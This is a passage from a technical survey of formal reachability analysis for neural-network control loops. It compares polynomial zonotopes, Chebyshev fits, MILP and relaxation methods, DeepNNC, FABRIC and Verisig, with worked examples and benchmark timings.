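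In Example B, the initial state is x = 1 + 0.2α, and the Taylor fit at 1 gives tanh(x) ≈ 0.762 + 0.084α − 0.013α², with an error below 0.001. The next state is therefore about 0.238 + 0.116α + 0.013α², plus the error. Part of the linear term cancels without any conversion. The exact range of this enclosure is about [0.134, 0.368]. The zonotope with shared factors gives [0.088, 0.414], and the true range is [0.136, 0.366].

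If the ranges and error bounds are exact, the second step also proves that the state stays positive, but only by about 0.0008. The sampling margin of 0.001 would invalidate this proof. A smaller margin would restore it but require more samples.

Kochdumper and colleagues compared their method with published results for other tools. These are times in seconds for loops with ReLU controllers:

| Problem | Sherlock | JuliaReach | Polynomial zonotopes |
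|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 30 | 2,040 | 13 |
| Unicycle | 526 | 93 | 3 |
| Airplane | failed | 29 | 7 |
| Cruise control | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Single pendulum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gap was wider for smooth controllers. With a tanh network in the cruise-control problem, polynomial zonotopes took 2 seconds, while the Taylor-model tools were slower: POLAR took 312 seconds and Verisig 2.0 took 1,512. However, polynomial zonotopes failed on one tanh problem with two state variables, which POLAR solved in 3 seconds.

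The other tools' times come from earlier papers, so small differences mean little. But different computers cannot explain factors of more than a hundred. It is harder to say which part of the method accounts for the speedup, because CORA and JuliaReach differ in the plant algorithm, the fits to the neurons and the treatment of dependency.

The advantage was smaller for networks without a plant. On five ACAS Xu problems, the method used quadratic fits in the first two layers and linear fits in the rest, split the input set, and took between 0.16 and 0.43 seconds. The star-set tool nnenum was faster on four of the five.

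### Where to raise the degree

Linear fits in every layer may be too loose, but quadratic fits in every layer of a deep network produce too many terms. *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) presents an algorithm that chooses the degree for each neuron. The algorithm starts with linear fits everywhere and checks the property. If the check fails, it raises the degree where this should help most and tries again, until it finds a proof or reaches the round limit.

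To choose the neurons, the program ranks them by fitting error multiplied by sensitivity. Sensitivity measures how strongly a small change in a neuron's input affects the network's outputs. The program computes it from derivatives at a random point of the input set. A neuron with an error of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 0.01 scores 0.001, so it ranks below one with an error of 0.02 and a sensitivity of 0.5, which scores 0.01.

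The program can refine either the highest-scoring neurons in a layer or the whole layer. Refining the whole layer usually worked better. The number of terms depends on the highest degree used in the layer, so raising the other neurons to that degree adds no generators.

Higher degrees also make the term-by-term bounds looser. Ladner and Althoff give the example α₁ − α₁α₂², which lies in [−1, 1] because 1 − α₂² is between 0 and 1, but bounding each term separately gives [−2, 2]. Their program therefore stores each neuron's input range from earlier rounds and uses the tightest lower and upper bounds found so far. The first round is especially useful because all its fits are linear, so for a box of inputs the sets are zonotopes, whose ranges are easy to compute exactly.

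In tests on random sigmoid networks, the combined score was no better than simpler rules for the shallowest networks, but it gave the tightest output set in nine cases out of ten for networks with seven sigmoid layers. The program was up to a thousand times faster than a simple alternative that raised every neuron's degree in each round and did not reuse earlier bounds.

Ladner and Althoff prove that the enclosure of a network's output converges to the true set if the number of rounds and generators is unlimited and the sampling margin shrinks to zero. In practice, the limit on generators restricts the use of higher-degree fits. If a layer's output is limited to a million generators, a quadratic fit can start from about 1,000, but a fit of degree 5 can start from only about 16. The program therefore has to simplify the set before it applies the higher-degree fit, and in some of the tests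 this simplification eventually made the sets grow uncontrollably.

They also tested the method on the competition's quadrotor, which has to settle at a given height within five seconds. With linear fits, the sets grew rapidly after a few control steps, and CORA returned "unknown" after 15 seconds. A single refinement, of the first activation layer, let CORA prove the property in 296 seconds. The program chose this refinement for the initial set and kept it for all later steps, which saved time. This may not suit every control loop, since the neurons that matter can change as the state moves. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA's 2026 competition entry still combines polynomial zonotopes with automatic refinement.

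### Taylor fits and complex poles

A Chebyshev polynomial can stay accurate over a wide range where a Taylor polynomial fails. Xie and Alanwar explain when this happens and how much it matters in a control loop. They keep the polynomial zonotopes and only replace the Taylor polynomial with a Chebyshev interpolant, which matches the function at points spread across the range and packed more densely near its ends.

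Taylor fits are limited by poles, points where a function becomes infinite. A Taylor series converges only in a disc that reaches from the expansion point to the nearest pole, even if the function is smooth at every real number. Sigmoid and tanh have no poles on the real line, but they do have complex ones. The nearest to 0 are ±πi for sigmoid and ±πi/2 for tanh.

Their theorem considers a range with midpoint m and half-width w. The nearest poles are a simple pair off the real line, at distance d from m, and all other singularities lie farther away than both d and w. As the degree N grows:

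- A Taylor fit can guarantee an error of at most ε only if w is no more than about d·ε^(1/N). If w exceeds d, the error eventually grows without limit as N increases.
- A Chebyshev fit can guarantee any ε for any w, provided the degree is high enough. For wide ranges the required degree grows roughly in proportion to w/d.

The proof of the second part uses an ellipse around the range in the complex plane. If the function is at most M in absolute value on this ellipse, the Chebyshev error is at most 4M/((ρ − 1)ρᴺ), where ρ is a number above 1 that grows with the ellipse. The ellipse can be thin enough to exclude the poles, as it must, whereas the Taylor disc has to cover the whole range.

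The function 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1], mentioned earlier, has poles at ±i/5, so its Taylor series 1 − 25x² + 625x⁴ − … converges only for |x| < 0.2. At x = 1, the term of degree 10 is −9,765,625, which is why the Taylor enclosure was millions of times too wide. For sigmoid on [−4, 4], which extends just beyond the radius of convergence π, the error at degree 10 is 3.46 for Taylor and 0.00044 for Chebyshev.

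A controller that switches smoothly between two modes may use sigmoid(x/τ), where a smaller τ gives a sharper switch. The nearest poles are then √(m² + π²τ²) from the range's midpoint m, so the Taylor limit is strictest when the range is centred on the switch, and it shrinks as τ decreases. In Example B, the range has a half-width of 0.2 and the nearest poles of tanh are about 1.86 from its midpoint. The range is far from the limit, which explains why the Taylor fit worked well there.

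CORA's regression fits don't have this weakness, because they also use points from the whole range. Xie and Alanwar's closed-loop tests don't include regression, but in a separate test with a rational function, a polynomial that minimized the average squared error did almost as well as Chebyshev. Its output set had 1.22 times the true area, compared with 1.17 for Chebyshev, although the two input sets had slightly different shapes. Chebyshev still has a formula that bounds the error in advance, whereas CORA has to bound each regression fit's error afterwards. Xie and Alanwar's result therefore matters more for tools that use Taylor expansions for the plant or the network.

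### What the better fit changes in a loop

Xie and Alanwar measured how large an initial set each fit could handle over a fixed number of steps, using degree-4 polynomials and otherwise identical programs.

| System | Largest initial set, Chebyshev relative to Taylor |
|---|---|
| TORA with sigmoid and tanh controllers | 1.25–1.67 |
| Oscillator with rational damping | 1.11–1.22 |
| Oscillator with a sigmoid switch | 1.09–1.16 |
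| Pendulum | 1.07–1.16 |
| Cruise control with a tanh controller | 1.05 |
| Planetary orbit | 1.02 |
| Two oscillators with polynomial equations | 1 |

These modest gains can still determine whether a property is proved. For one initial set of the rationally damped oscillator, the Taylor version lost its enclosure at step 17 of 100 and returned "unknown", while the Chebyshev version proved the property. The same happened with the sigmoid switch, where the Taylor version lost its enclosure at step 21. On the initial sets used in the TORA and cruise-control benchmarks, the two versions agreed to eight significant digits. With the sigmoid controller, TORA's initial set had to be about 76 times as wide before the Taylor version failed, and about 102 times as wide before the Chebyshev version did.

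The gains are much smaller than one might expect from the theorem because the fit is only one source of error. The program stores its remainders in a box, which grows through the wrapping effect with either fit. Splitting the sets also removes much of the difference between the Taylor and Chebyshev versions. In one test, the Taylor version needed two pieces and the Chebyshev version needed one. With larger sets, the counts were three and two, then four and three.

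How a tool bounds its polynomial's error can matter as much as which polynomial it uses. In Xie and Alanwar's first experiments, the advantage over the Taylor version was 1.33 to 1.38 in some loops. The advantage fell to between 1.09 and 1.22 when they gave the Taylor version tighter error bounds, because the earlier bounds had been 9 to 30 times the true error for the sigmoid switches.

In some cases theory predicts little or no difference. If the update rule is a polynomial, neither version has to fit anything, and the results were identical in all 280 pairs of runs. Sine, cosine and the exponential function have no poles, so the advantage in width is at most a factor of two. If the nearest singularity lies on the real line, as in the gravity term of the orbit, it must lie outside the range, and both fits converge. The theorem does not apply to ReLU, which has a corner instead of poles,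 and the Chebyshev fit gave no improvement on a ReLU controller from the competition.

All these closed-loop results are for discrete-time models, which affects the pendulum comparison with TMJets, JuliaReach's plant tool. Xie and Alanwar's Taylor version handled initial sets 1.4 to 2.2 times as large at the wider swings, but TMJets was enclosing the solutions of the differential equation, which is harder.

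## Bounding the next state by optimization

Optimization can bound the next state directly, without carrying a set through the network and the plant as the methods so far do. For each of m chosen directions c₁, …, cₘ, one finds the largest value dᵢ of cᵢ·F(x) over all states x in the current set, where F(x) is again the state one control step after x. Every possible next state y satisfies cᵢ·y ≤ dᵢ for each i, and these inequalities define the new enclosure. If the directions point both ways along each axis, the enclosure is a box, and a plant with n state variables needs 2n maximizations per step.

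Exact maxima give the smallest enclosure with those face directions. A dᵢ that is too large only moves a face outwards, so a method can solve an easier problem or stop early and still be sound, as long as it never returns a value below the true maximum.

### ReLU in a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can describe a ReLU neuron exactly. Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, use a standard encoding with one binary variable b, which is either 0 or 1. If the neuron's input z lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the output y satisfies

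- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- y ≤ z − l(1 − b)
- y ≤ ub

If b = 1, the second line gives y ≤ z, so y = z and z cannot be negative. If b = 0, the third line gives y ≤ 0, so y = 0 and z cannot be positive.

In Example A the neuron's input is the state x, with l = −1 and u = 1. The constraints are y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ x + 1 − b and y ≤ b, and the next state is x − y. With b = 1, the next state is 0. With b = 0, it is x, which lies in [−1, 0]. The next state therefore has a maximum of 0 and a minimum of −1, which gives the true set [−1, 0].

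To avoid trying every combination of binary values, solvers usually start by letting b take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the MILP into a linear program. For a ReLU neuron, this relaxation is the triangle that NNV uses. The solver drops the problem if the relaxed optimum is no better than a solution it already has. Otherwise, it splits the problem into two cases, with one binary variable fixed at 0 in the first and at 1 in the second, and repeats the process on each.

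In Example A the triangle already gives the right maximum and minimum, so the solver doesn't need to split the problem into cases. It does for the two-neuron controller u = −x, where the true next state is always 0 but the relaxation allows 0.5. The number of cases depends on which neuron the solver fixes first. If it starts with ReLU(−x), the relaxed maximum falls to 0 in both cases, so three linear programs are enough. If it starts with ReLU(x), the relaxed maximum stays at 0.5 in both cases and the solver has to fix the other neuron too. That takes seven linear programs, unless the solver recalculates the neurons' input ranges after each choice. With n unstable neurons there can be 2ⁿ combinations, so solving time can grow exponentially. According to *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (2020), even deciding whether a set of mixed-integer linear constraints has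 any solution is NP-hard.

The encoding is exact with any valid bounds l and u, but the bounds affect the solving time. At z = 0, the relaxed output can be as high as 0.5 if the range is [−1, 1] and as high as 5 if it is [−10, 10]. A looser relaxation lets the solver rule out fewer cases. If the solver runs out of time, it can still report a proven bound on the optimum, which the tool can use as a sound but looser face.

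### Local and global search in Sherlock

Sherlock's range analysis, presented in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), finds the largest output of a single-output ReLU network by alternating between solving a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) and running a search that takes less computation.

1. Local search starts from a sampled input and follows the gradient uphill. As *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* explains, it improves the output within one linear piece of the network.
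2. Global search solves a MILP for an input whose output exceeds the best value so far by at least a chosen margin ε. If there is one, local search continues from it. If there is none, the best value plus ε is an upper bound on the output.

Minimization works the same way. To find the smallest control input in Example A, suppose local search starts at x = −0.5. The controller −ReLU(x) is flat there, so local search stops with the value 0, which is not the minimum. The MILP then finds an x for which the output is −ε or less. This x must be positive, so local search can follow the slope from there down to −1 at x = 1. A second MILP shows that no x gives −1 − ε or less.

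Each successful MILP improves the value by at least ε, which limits the number of rounds. The solver can also stop at the first input that is good enough. The last MILP is still hard because the solver has to rule out every input. The 2017 paper lists a faster replacement for this step as future work.

Even an exact range of the network's outputs does not capture how the control depends on the state. Sherlock captures this dependence by fitting a polynomial to the network and using optimization to bound the polynomial's error.

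### Plant and network in one program: OVERT

Putting the plant into the same MILP as the network also preserves the dependency, because both then use the same variable x. This is easy for a linear plant in discrete time, since its update rule is already a linear constraint. VenMAS, a tool described in *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez et al., 2020), requires the plant's update rule to be piecewise linear. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki et al., 2021) extends the approach to nonlinear rules by replacing each nonlinear function with piecewise linear bounds.

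OVERT first rewrites the rule as a list of small equations, each with at most one simple operation, so that every remaining nonlinear function has a single variable. In the unicycle model, for example, the car's position changes at the rate x₄cos(x₃), where x₄ is the speed and x₃ the heading. OVERT introduces v₁ = cos(x₃) and rewrites the product x₄v₁ using the identity ab = exp(log a + log b), which holds for positive a and b. If a quantity can be zero or negative, OVERT first shifts and scales it into a positive range, which adds only linear terms to the product.

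OVERT then bounds each of these functions from both sides. Where a function curves upwards, straight lines between points on its graph (secants) lie above it and tangents lie below it. Where it curves downwards, secants lie below it and tangents above. OVERT places the points to minimize the area between the function and its bounds. For x² on [−1, 1], a single secant gives the upper bound 1, which is too high by 1 at x = 0. Two secants that meet at 0 give the upper bound |x|, which is at most 1/4 too high. More pieces make the bounds tighter, but the MILP may need more binary variables to choose between the pieces.

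The resulting program can check safety without computing any reachable set. The solver looks for an initial state and a sequence of steps that satisfy all the constraints and end in the unsafe set. If no such sequence exists, the loop is safe. If the solver finds one, it may be spurious, because the piecewise linear bounds also allow steps that the plant cannot take. Johnson and colleagues describe OVERT as sound "modulo finite precision arithmetic", meaning the guarantee ignores rounding errors.

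### One step at a time or many at once

OVERT can also compute reachable sets, either by solving each step separately or by solving several together. The one-step version finds a box around the next states and starts the next step from only that box. As with the boxes in NNV's approximate loop analysis, this brings back the wrapping effect when there are two or more state variables, even if the solver finds the exact optimum at every step.

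The many-step version includes a copy of the plant and the network for each step and maximizes the last state over the initial set. It puts no box around the states between steps, so for the plant that rotates a square by 45 degrees per step, it finds the exact width after any number of steps. According to *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), the many-step version preserves the dependencies between state variables and between different times that the one-step version discards.

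However, the program grows with every step. The unicycle's controller has 500 hidden neurons, so a program for all 50 control steps repeats them 50 times, for a total of 25,000, and every unstable one needs a binary variable. Sidrane and colleagues therefore combine the two versions. The tool solves a block of steps together, encloses the result in a box, and starts the next block from that box. The piecewise linear bounds hold only over a known range of states, so the tool still needs a box for every step inside a block, but these boxes don't replace the exact connections between the steps.

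### Bounding products on a grid: OvertPoly

Turning a product into logarithms and an exponential adds three functions that OVERT has to bound, and each adds some error. OvertPoly, its 2025 successor by Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, keeps OVERT's bounds for functions of one variable but combines them into an enclosure of the whole expression. For x₄cos(x₃), it would use a grid of points in the plane of x₃ and x₄, with lower and upper bounds on the expression at each point. It divides the grid into triangles and interpolates both bounds linearly across each triangle. The MILP then selects a triangle and allows any value between the two interpolated bounds.

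In the 2026 paper, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett timed both tools on discrete-time versions of the competition's problems. The program OVERTVerify uses OVERT's bounds to compute reachable sets. Times are in seconds.

| Problem | OVERTVerify | OvertPoly | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 111 | 12 | 60.4 |
| TORA | 984 | 562 | 2 |
| Unicycle | 16,348 | 3,941 | 13.3 |
| Single pendulum (property is false) | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

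OvertPoly was faster than its predecessor, OVERTVerify, on the three harder problems, but CORA was about 300 times faster than OvertPoly on the unicycle. Neither OVERTVerify nor OvertPoly produced the tightest final set on any problem in the comparison, which also included three other tools, even though MILP methods are supposed to make up for their slowness with greater precision. One likely reason is that they enclose their results in boxes, while CORA uses shapes that can tilt and bend. The two tools supported only four of the 12 problems, mostly because their encoding requires ReLU controllers.

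These results are for forward Euler models of the plants, so the proofs do not cover the differential equations themselves.

### Linear and semidefinite relaxations

Reach-LP and Reach-SDP, two methods for linear plants, avoid binary variables altogether.

Reach-LP first computes two linear functions of the state, one below and one above the network's output over the current set. Substituting them into the plant's rule gives linear bounds on the next state, and a linear program maximizes them. In Example A, ReLU(x) lies below (x + 1)/2 and above λx for any slope λ between 0 and 1. The next state x − ReLU(x) then lies between (x − 1)/2 and (1 − λ)x, which gives the enclosure [−1, 1 − λ]. The result can depend heavily on the choice of slope, since the enclosure is exact with λ = 1 but grows to [−1, 1] with λ = 0.

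Reach-SDP, introduced by Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) in *Reach-SDP*, describes each activation function by quadratic constraints. A ReLU neuron with input z and output y satisfies y(z − y) = 0, because y is either 0 or z. In Example A the input is x, and we can write

x² = y² + 2y(x − y) + (x − y)².

The middle term is 0, so (x − y)² is at most x², which is at most 1. The next state x − y is therefore at least −1. It is also at most 0 because y ≥ x, so the bounds are exact. A semidefinite program automates this kind of argument by searching for the combination of the known quadratic constraints that proves the best bound. This takes much more computation than a linear program because the unknowns include a matrix that grows with the number of neurons. Hu and colleagues demonstrated the method on a quadrotor with a linear model and a network that imitates a slower controller.

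*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) introduced Reach-LP, a more scalable version of Reach-SDP. It also allowed for uncertainty in the plant and split the initial set into pieces, running the analysis on each one. In Zhang and Xu's test on a small problem, the double integrator, Reach-SDP without splitting gave somewhat tighter bounds than Reach-LP without splitting but took about 1,800 times as long. Reach-LP with splitting gave much tighter bounds than either and was still about 60 times faster than Reach-SDP without splitting.

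### More directions than a box

Adding face directions reduces the wrapping effect without optimizing over many steps at once. In the rotation example, suppose the enclosure may have diagonal faces as well as horizontal and vertical ones. After one step the square becomes a diamond, which the diagonal faces fit exactly. After another step it is an upright square again. Using eight directions instead of four removes all the growth, but this fixed list works only because the plant turns by exactly 45 degrees each step. If it turned by 30 degrees, some of the sets would have sides that match none of the directions.

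*Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) computes new directions at every step. If the map y = Wx + b is invertible, the inequality c·x ≤ d becomes (cW⁻¹)·y ≤ d + cW⁻¹b, so a face with direction c maps to a face with direction cW⁻¹. For the rotating plant, the faces turn with the set. If W has no inverse, the method uses a generalized inverse and adds any directions needed to keep the set bounded. After each ReLU layer, it adds the directions for the constraints that no output is negative. It computes directions separately for the plant's linear part and for the controller, combines the two lists, and removes directions within about 11 degrees of another.

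For each direction, the program maximizes over the initial box instead of the previous enclosure. As in OVERT's many-step version, this prevents errors in one enclosure from affecting the next. The state normally reaches the plant without passing through the network, but many network tools accept only plain sequences of layers. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore use the identity x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) to send the state through extra ReLU neurons beside the controller, which turns the loop into one ordinary network. The program repeatedly splits the initial box and bounds the network on each piece until the maximum is accurate enough.

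They compared the method with Reach-LP on a double integrator and on a linear quadrotor model with six state variables. Their plots show that the method's sets are much tighter than Reach-LP's, especially at later steps. On the quadrotor, the method solved 426 optimization problems for 12 steps and took 214 seconds. Reach-LP took 19 seconds when simulations guided its splitting, and with uniform splitting it had not finished after 27 hours. The initial set was small, though, at most 0.1 wide in any variable and 0.0002 wide in the speeds. With wider sets or more variables, the number of pieces could grow exponentially.

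### The loop as a black box: DeepNNC

All these methods need the network's weights. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) presents DeepNNC, which needs only a simulator and a limit on how fast the result can change with the starting state. Let φ(x) be one coordinate of the state at a chosen time when the loop starts from x. The limit is a Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving the starting state by a distance d changes φ by at most Ld.

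For a single state variable, suppose that DeepNNC has simulated the loop from a and b. Starting at a, φ can fall no faster than a line with slope −L, and it has to rise to φ(b) no faster than a line with slope L. The two lines meet at the height

R = (φ(a) + φ(b))/2 − L(b − a)/2,

so φ cannot be lower than R between a and b. DeepNNC next simulates the starting state where the lines meet, which splits the interval in two. It then continues with the interval that has the lowest R, until R is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest value it has simulated. To find a maximum, it minimizes −φ.

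In Example A, the state after one step is min(x, 0), and L = 1 is a valid Lipschitz constant. The simulations from −1 and 1 end at −1 and 0, so the lower bound is R = −0.5 − 1 = −1.5. The lines meet at x = −0.5, and a third simulation from there ends at −0.5. Splitting the interval at this point gives R = −1 on both parts. This equals the lowest simulated value, so three simulations are enough to prove that the minimum is exactly −1.

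With several state variables, DeepNNC nests the searches. For each value of x₁ it tries, it runs a complete search over x₂, and so on. If each search tries k values, n variables require kⁿ simulations. For k = 10, that is a million simulations for six variables and a trillion for 12. In a test on the 12-variable airplane, Zhang and colleagues let only six variables vary, and only within [0.9, 1] instead of the competition's [0, 1].

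In a comparison on six benchmarks, with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and mixed controllers, DeepNNC took between 0.4 and 3.7 seconds, Sherlock between 3 and 143, Verisig 2.0 between 7 and 190, and ReachNN* between 5 and 13,350. In the six cases with published areas, DeepNNC's sets were 4 to 77 per cent smaller than those of Verisig 2.0. They were between 1.8 and 26 times as large as the convex hull of 1,000 simulated runs, a rough estimate of the true set.

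These results are difficult to compare with the others because DeepNNC estimates L from its own simulations, by taking the steepest slope between neighbouring points and multiplying it by a factor greater than 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method is sound at every iteration, but the proof requires L to be large enough, and no finite number of simulations can guarantee that. The controller from the first section that misbehaves only on a strip of width 0.000001 would probably behave normally at every simulated point, and DeepNNC would then return a set that leaves out reachable states.

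One could use a proven constant instead, but it may be far too large. Zhang and colleagues derive the bound (L_u L_n τ + 1)e^(L_x τ) for one control step of length τ, where L_x and L_u bound how strongly the plant's velocity depends on the state and on the control, and L_n is the network's constant. In Example A this gives 2 per step, or about a million after 20 steps, although the true constant is 1 for any number of steps. Like interval arithmetic, the formula adds the effects of state and control, while the real loop subtracts one from the other.

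### Working backward from the goal: FABRIC

Forward enclosures are usually loosest at the end of the run, where a reach proof needs them to be tightest. Computing the last few steps backward from the target can avoid this problem. Suppose the goal in Example A is [−0.2, 0.2]. The loop enters the goal in one step from every state in [−0.2, 1], a set three times as wide. A forward enclosure that fits inside this larger set is enough to prove the property.

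Reach and avoid questions need different backward sets. For a reach question, every state in the computed set must lead to the goal, so the set has to be an inner approximation, which may leave out some states that also lead to the goal. For an avoid question, the computed set must contain every state that could lead to the unsafe set, so it has to be an outer approximation.

An outer approximation uses the same kind of optimization as before, but it constrains the next state to the target and maximizes or minimizes the current state. This is difficult because the bounds on the network and the plant must hold wherever the current state might be. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) narrows the region of possible current states by first finding all states from which some permitted control input leads to the target. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*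 (2021) notes that even this region can be large, which makes the bounds on the network loose.

In FABRIC, Akinwande and colleagues instead start with the whole operating range and repeat the calculation. Each round produces a smaller box, which becomes the range for the next round and allows tighter bounds. After up to ten rounds, the outer set for the unicycle had about a fortieth of the volume that the earlier nonlinear method gave, and it took less time to compute. For a six-variable aircraft attitude problem, the volume was nearly 3,000 times smaller. Part of the difference arises because the earlier method often reached its time limit and had to report loose bounds.

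For inner approximations, the variant that did best overall samples states from the outer set and simulates them. It finds the largest box inside the convex hull of the samples that reach the target, then uses forward analysis to check that the entire box leads into the target. The method uses the samples only to choose a candidate box, so the proof does not depend on them.

FABRIC combines forward and backward analysis. It proves a reach property if the last forward enclosure lies inside the goal's inner backward set. It proves an avoid property if no forward enclosure touches the unsafe set and the last one also misses all of the unsafe set's outer backward sets. The table gives times in seconds for the largest controllers tested, and the forward-only column is for OvertPoly.

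| Problem | Forward only | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Unicycle | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Attitude control | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

FABRIC's largest speedup was 7.6 times, for the reach question on the unicycle. It ran backward for only the last three of the 50 steps, which suggests that the forward-only analysis spent most of its time on the last few steps. But a single forward run answers both questions, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each. If we add FABRIC's two times, its speedup on the unicycle falls to 3.7 times, and it takes about twice as long as forward analysis alone on attitude control. On TORA, the backward steps took longer than the whole forward analysis. Akinwande and colleagues chose the number of backward steps by hand for each problem and left choosing it automatically to future work.

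## Sigmoid and tanh networks rewritten as hybrid systems: Verisig

The first version of Verisig, a tool from the University of Pennsylvania, turned the network into differential equations and combined them with the plant's. It then passed the whole loop to Flow*, the Taylor-model tool for plants, so it needed no separate method for the network. The translation works for sigmoid and tanh networks and is exact, so all the error comes from Flow*. Later versions still use Taylor models but dropped these equations because solving them took too long.

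### Hybrid systems

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden jumps. It has a finite number of modes, each with its own differential equation for the state variables. A jump takes the system from one mode to another or back to the same one. Each jump has a guard, the condition under which it can happen, and a reset, which gives some variables new values. For example, a bouncing ball has a single mode, in which it moves under gravity, and a jump from that mode back to itself. The guard is that the ball has reached the ground, and the reset reverses its velocity and reduces its speed. Flow* can enclose the reachable sets of such systems as well as those of single differential equations.

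### A neuron as a differential equation

The slope of sigmoid, s(1 − s), depends only on the function's value s. To compute sigmoid(x) for a given input x, Ivanov and colleagues define g(t) = sigmoid(xt) and treat t as time. The chain rule gives

g′ = x·g(1 − g), with g(0) = sigmoid(0) = 1/2.

At t = 1, g equals sigmoid(x), so solving this equation for one unit of time computes the neuron's output. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh², and the same steps give

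g′ = x(1 − g²), with g(0) = 0.

We can check this for x = 1. Dividing by 1 − g² and integrating gives ½·ln((1 + g)/(1 − g)) = t. At t = 1 this means (1 + g)/(1 − g) = e², so g = (e² − 1)/(e² + 1), or about 0.762, which is tanh(1).

Both right-hand sides are polynomials, so Taylor models handle them easily. The input x becomes a variable with x′ = 0, and Flow* can solve the equation for a whole set of inputs at once.

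### From layers to modes

The hybrid system has one mode for each hidden layer. Each neuron in the layer has a variable J, which holds its input and stays constant, and a variable P, which moves from its starting value to the neuron's output. The next layer reuses these variables, so a network with N neurons in each hidden layer needs 2N variables, plus a clock and the control inputs, however many layers it has.

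For a sigmoid controller, one control step goes as follows.

1. At the sampling time, a jump computes each J in the first hidden layer from the plant's state, using the layer's weights and constants. It sets every P to 1/2 and the clock to 0.
2. Each P follows P′ = J·P(1 − P) for one unit of time.
3. The next jump computes the new J's from the P's, then sets the P's back to 1/2 and the clock to 0. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the last hidden layer has finished.
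4. A jump computes the control input u from the last P's and returns to the plant's mode.
5. The plant moves for one control step with u held constant.

Example B, with the plant x′ = u and the controller u = −tanh(x), needs only two modes. From x = 1, the first jump sets J = 1 and P = 0. In the network mode, P rises to 0.762 while x stays at 1. The second jump sets u = −0.762, and in the plant mode x falls to 0.238.

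Time in the network modes is fictitious and serves only to compute the activation functions, so the plant must not move while it passes. The hybrid system sets the derivatives of all the plant's variables to zero in these modes and uses a separate clock for the plant. If a controller with three hidden layers acts every tenth of a second, a five-second run of the plant also takes 150 units of network time. Freezing the plant models a network that computes its output instantly. To model a computing delay, the hybrid system would have to let the plant keep moving under the old control input until the new one is ready.

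Flow* represents the plant's state and the network's variables as Taylor models over the same initial set. The control input is a polynomial in the initial state plus a remainder, so it can partly cancel against the plant's state. Unlike JuliaReach and NNV, Verisig does not need to convert between set shapes. The plant can also have modes and jumps of its own.

### What the decidability theorem covers

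Ivanov and colleagues also asked whether some algorithm can always decide if a sigmoid network's outputs satisfy a given property for all inputs in a box. They prove that one exists for networks with a single hidden layer, provided that the property consists of polynomial statements with integer coefficients and that three conditions hold:

- The weights are rational numbers.
- For every constant b in the hidden layer, eᵇ is rational.
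- For both ends α of each input's range, e^(α/d) is rational, where d is the product of the denominators of the hidden layer's weights.

The proof removes the exponentials by changing variables. Suppose a neuron computes sigmoid(3y/2 + b), so d = 2. With z = e^(−y/2), its output becomes 1/(1 + e^(−b)z³). Since e^(−b) is rational, the question is now about polynomials in z, and Tarski's procedure decides every question of this kind.

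A small change can usually satisfy the conditions. In this example, the input range [0, 1] fails because e^(1/2) is irrational. Widening the range to [0, 2·ln 1.65], or about [0, 1.0016], is enough, and a proof for the wider range also covers the original one.

The change of variables does not work for deeper networks, because the second hidden layer applies an exponential to the outputs of the first. For these networks the problem is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement in number theory about exponentials, is true. A proof of the conjecture would settle Tarski's open problem, mentioned earlier for smooth activation functions.

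The theorem covers only a single pass through the network, so it requires no assumptions about the plant and leaves closed-loop reachability undecidable in general.

Decidability also does not make the problem practical to solve. The known procedures for polynomial statements can take time exponential in the number of variables, and the polynomials here can have very high degrees. For example, if the weights have four decimals, a weight of 1.2345 can become an exponent of 12,345, even if d is replaced by the smallest common denominator. Verisig therefore uses Flow*, which may return "unknown". Another tool, dReach, can decide such questions up to a chosen tolerance, but Ivanov and colleagues found that it did not scale as well.

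### Mountain Car and a quadrotor

The first case study was Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement-learning problem in which a car with a weak engine must back up the opposite slope to gain enough momentum to reach the top of a hill. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output. A run earns 100 points for reaching the top and loses points for using the engine. The usual test requires an average reward of at least 90 over 100 random runs, but Ivanov and colleagues wanted to prove a reward of at least 90 for every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4.

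Ivanov and colleagues split this range into 13 pieces because the controller acts very differently from different starting positions. Verisig proved the property for 12 of them, taking 465 to 1,424 seconds each and about three hours in total. It could not prove the property for the leftmost piece, [−0.6, −0.59], and a simulation from −0.6 earned only 88 points. Random testing could easily have missed this failure, since the average over many runs would still pass. The team suggests retraining the controller with more runs that start in the failing range.

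In the second case study, a quadrotor had to stay within 0.32 metres of a planned path to avoid obstacles. The plant had six state variables, and the controller had two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons. Only two of the starting coordinates varied, each over a range 0.1 metres wide. Verisig proved the property for all 16 pieces of the initial set in a total of about seven and a half hours.

The quadrotor was harder mainly because its controller outputs one of eight fixed actions instead of a continuous value. If an enclosure contains states that lead to different actions, Verisig must follow each action separately, and the number of paths can grow exponentially over the 30 control steps.

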